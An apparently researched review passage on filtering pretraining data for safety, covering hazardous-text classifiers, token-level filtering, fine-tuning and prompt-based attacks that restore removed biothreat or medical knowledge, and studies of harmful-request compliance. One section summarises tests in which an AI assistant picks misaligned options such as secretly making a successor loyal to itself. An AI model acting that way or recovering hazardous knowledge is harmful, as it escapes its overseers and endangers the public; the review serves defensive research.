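Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of detecting hazardous text, using documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous). A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when they added the Claude classifier to the smaller one as a second step, the filtered model did slightly better on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one, so the classifier that did best on artificial documents did not help on the real corpus. In *DataComp-LM*, agreement with labels was also a poor guide to which filter was best.

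### Removing tokens instead of documents

When a long, otherwise harmless article contains two hazardous sentences, a document filter must either discard the whole article or leave the sentences in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They filtered out medical content as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve biology, the subject most closely related to it. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

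Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. In loss masking, medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never reaches the model. They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the full corpus.

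The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The exact figure of 7,000 is doubtful because it comes from a curve fitted to the unfiltered models. The largest of these probably used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so 7,000 would be an extrapolation.

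Token filtering's advantage over document filtering doesn't depend on that number. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering did less damage to performance in biology for the same damage to performance in medicine. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' written answers to health questions to be about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

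When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, as in the example of the 100 million documents, but it also removes more harmless text. In their experiments, stricter filters made the models somewhat worse at everything, though larger models came closer to losing only the medical knowledge.

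A classifier can also miss text that teaches a dangerous skill without mentioning the subject. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out documents by their measured influence on hazardous abilities, as do Chen and colleagues. This would be the reverse of MATES, which uses predicted influence on a model's performance to choose which documents to keep.

### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. They report that the models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore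 the filtered models' missing knowledge.

This is much better than earlier safeguards, some of which failed within a few dozen steps, but 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the text used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They argue that finding good training data would be harder, and note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, because it includes writing the test questions and because the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

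Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering when they compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to lose its internal representation of a subject. Restoring a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal as after RMU. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in their results comes from the filters.

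An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the paper with a search tool could read it without the model. But the model could still help that person if it can explain a paper they wouldn't otherwise understand.

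All these filtered models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few supplied in the prompt.

### Does filtering work on behaviour?

Removing harmful text can make a model easier to misuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on ordinary mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

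| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten versions explain sensitive subjects carefully. In one example, a parent answers a child's question about a photograph of a lynching. Marking harmful passages during pretraining, and avoiding those markers during generation, lowered the rate to about 8%.

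Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to see unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise from filtering is weak evidence for this, because they appear to have trained only one model per condition, and Chang and colleagues found that safety varies a lot between pretraining runs. The fall to 20% is harder to attribute to chance. But some of the added text consists of refusals, so it resembles the behaviour tested. The fall shows that including refusals in pretraining helps, which could be true even if the model didn't need to see unsafe material.

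O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two models from Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on filtered text. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the total. The more 4chan text they added, the more toxic the untreated models' output became, but the models also represented toxicity more distinctly. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity were about one percentage point better at recognising toxic text with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none.

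This made the toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues shifted the models' activity away from the toxic direction as the models generated text. With this steering, adding some 4chan text to the training data reduced toxic output, but adding too much raised it again. They trained two models for each mixture, which gives some protection against chance. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens, up to 25.7 billion instead of 20.1 billion, and the extra training might account for some of the improvement. C4 is also unusually clean, so the best amount of 4chan text to add to a corpus that already contains abuse could be zero.

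O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. A model can learn to be rude from ordinary words, but it can't deduce a laboratory protocol from them. This explanation fits most of the results, but it was made after the fact, and nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same corpus.

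Removing knowledge need not prevent a model from learning to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, repeating this with three seeds. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Perhaps it only had to distinguish a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

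### Filtering stories about AI

Some researchers worry that language models learn to misbehave from stories and articles in which AI systems misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. For one model, a keyword filter removed about 9% of the training documents, which contained most of the discussion of AI. Two others trained on the unfiltered text with about 1% artificial documents added, showing AI systems behaving either well or badly.

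Each test question describes a situation and gives two choices for what an AI assistant would do, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations from the first group of questions below, but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
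| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The result for new situations matters most, because training on text about the same situations can't explain the improvement there. The unfiltered model's 45% is less alarming than it looks, because choosing at random would give 50%.

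The effect also survived post-training. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. This suggests that text about bad AI doesn't simply teach bad behaviour, and it resembles Li and colleagues' result for toxic text.

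Adding the good examples lowered the average on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, with drops of 11 points each on ARC-E and PIQA. Adding them only near the end of pretraining lowered the average to 47% and kept most of the improvement in behaviour. Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs, so it's unclear how much of these losses is due to chance. Choosing the better of two written options is also very different from behaving well as an agent.

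### What do developers say they filter?

Developers disclose little about their safety filters. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Rathi and Radford describe basic filtering as part of most leading developers' safety work. Chen and colleagues give more detail, but they describe an experiment rather than the data used to train a released Claude model.

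Developers of open models have the most to gain from filtering, because anyone can remove a safeguard added after pretraining. Yet O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, reports having seen little from them about filtering. One reason to keep some details secret is that a full account of what a filter removed could guide someone looking for hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out.

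### Could a quality selector favour hazardous text?

Developers who filter for safety usually want high-quality text too, and the two aims may conflict. Wettig and colleagues found that QuRating rates text about cells, proteins and genes highly for required expertise and educational value. A biosecurity filter targets hazardous text in the same field. Selecting for these qualities therefore probably increases the share of hazardous biology in the training text, though this is an inference that none of these filtering studies tested.

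The effect could be large. The table shows how common hazardous documents would be in text selected from the earlier corpus, where one document in 10,000 is hazardous. It assumes that hazardous documents are rated two standard deviations above the average. The selector keeps 30 billion of every 260 billion tokens, as in QuRating's experiments.

| | Random selection | Sampling, τ = 2 | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
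| No hazard filter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Filter with 95% recall | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

The filter makes hazardous documents about 20 times rarer, but top-k selection then makes them almost nine times more common. Sampling increases their share much less. The filter also removes harmless science. It removes 1% of the corpus, but if its million false alarms were rated as highly as the hazardous documents, it would remove almost 9% of what top-k selection would otherwise have kept.

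There is some indirect evidence that quality selection increases specialist knowledge of this kind. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on biomedical tests when trained on FineWeb without the educational filter. That filter apparently selects more of the medical text that they then wanted to remove. One version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged 0.9% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 2.0% in the final stage. This is weaker evidence, because they deliberately added scientific papers to the final stage.

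Other selectors may behave differently. The quality classifier that Longpre and colleagues tested gave biomedical papers low scores, so filtering with it might reduce the amount of hazardous biology in the corpus. MATES and BLISS use passages from novels as their target, so there is no obvious reason why they would favour virology.

The two aims may still be compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8% of the documents from web text that had already passed DataComp-LM's quality filter, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But those benchmarks contain little advanced biology, so most of the harm to useful science probably wouldn't show up in the scores. A developer who needs that science could train a filtered model for the public and a fuller version for approved users. Rathi and Radford argue that this wouldn't require pretraining twice, because the developer could add the missing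 text later.

Someone could measure the conflict by running O'Brien and colleagues' published filtering code on the SlimPajama text that QuRating has already rated, and checking whether the filter flags a larger share of the documents QuRating rates highly. This wouldn't require training a language model.
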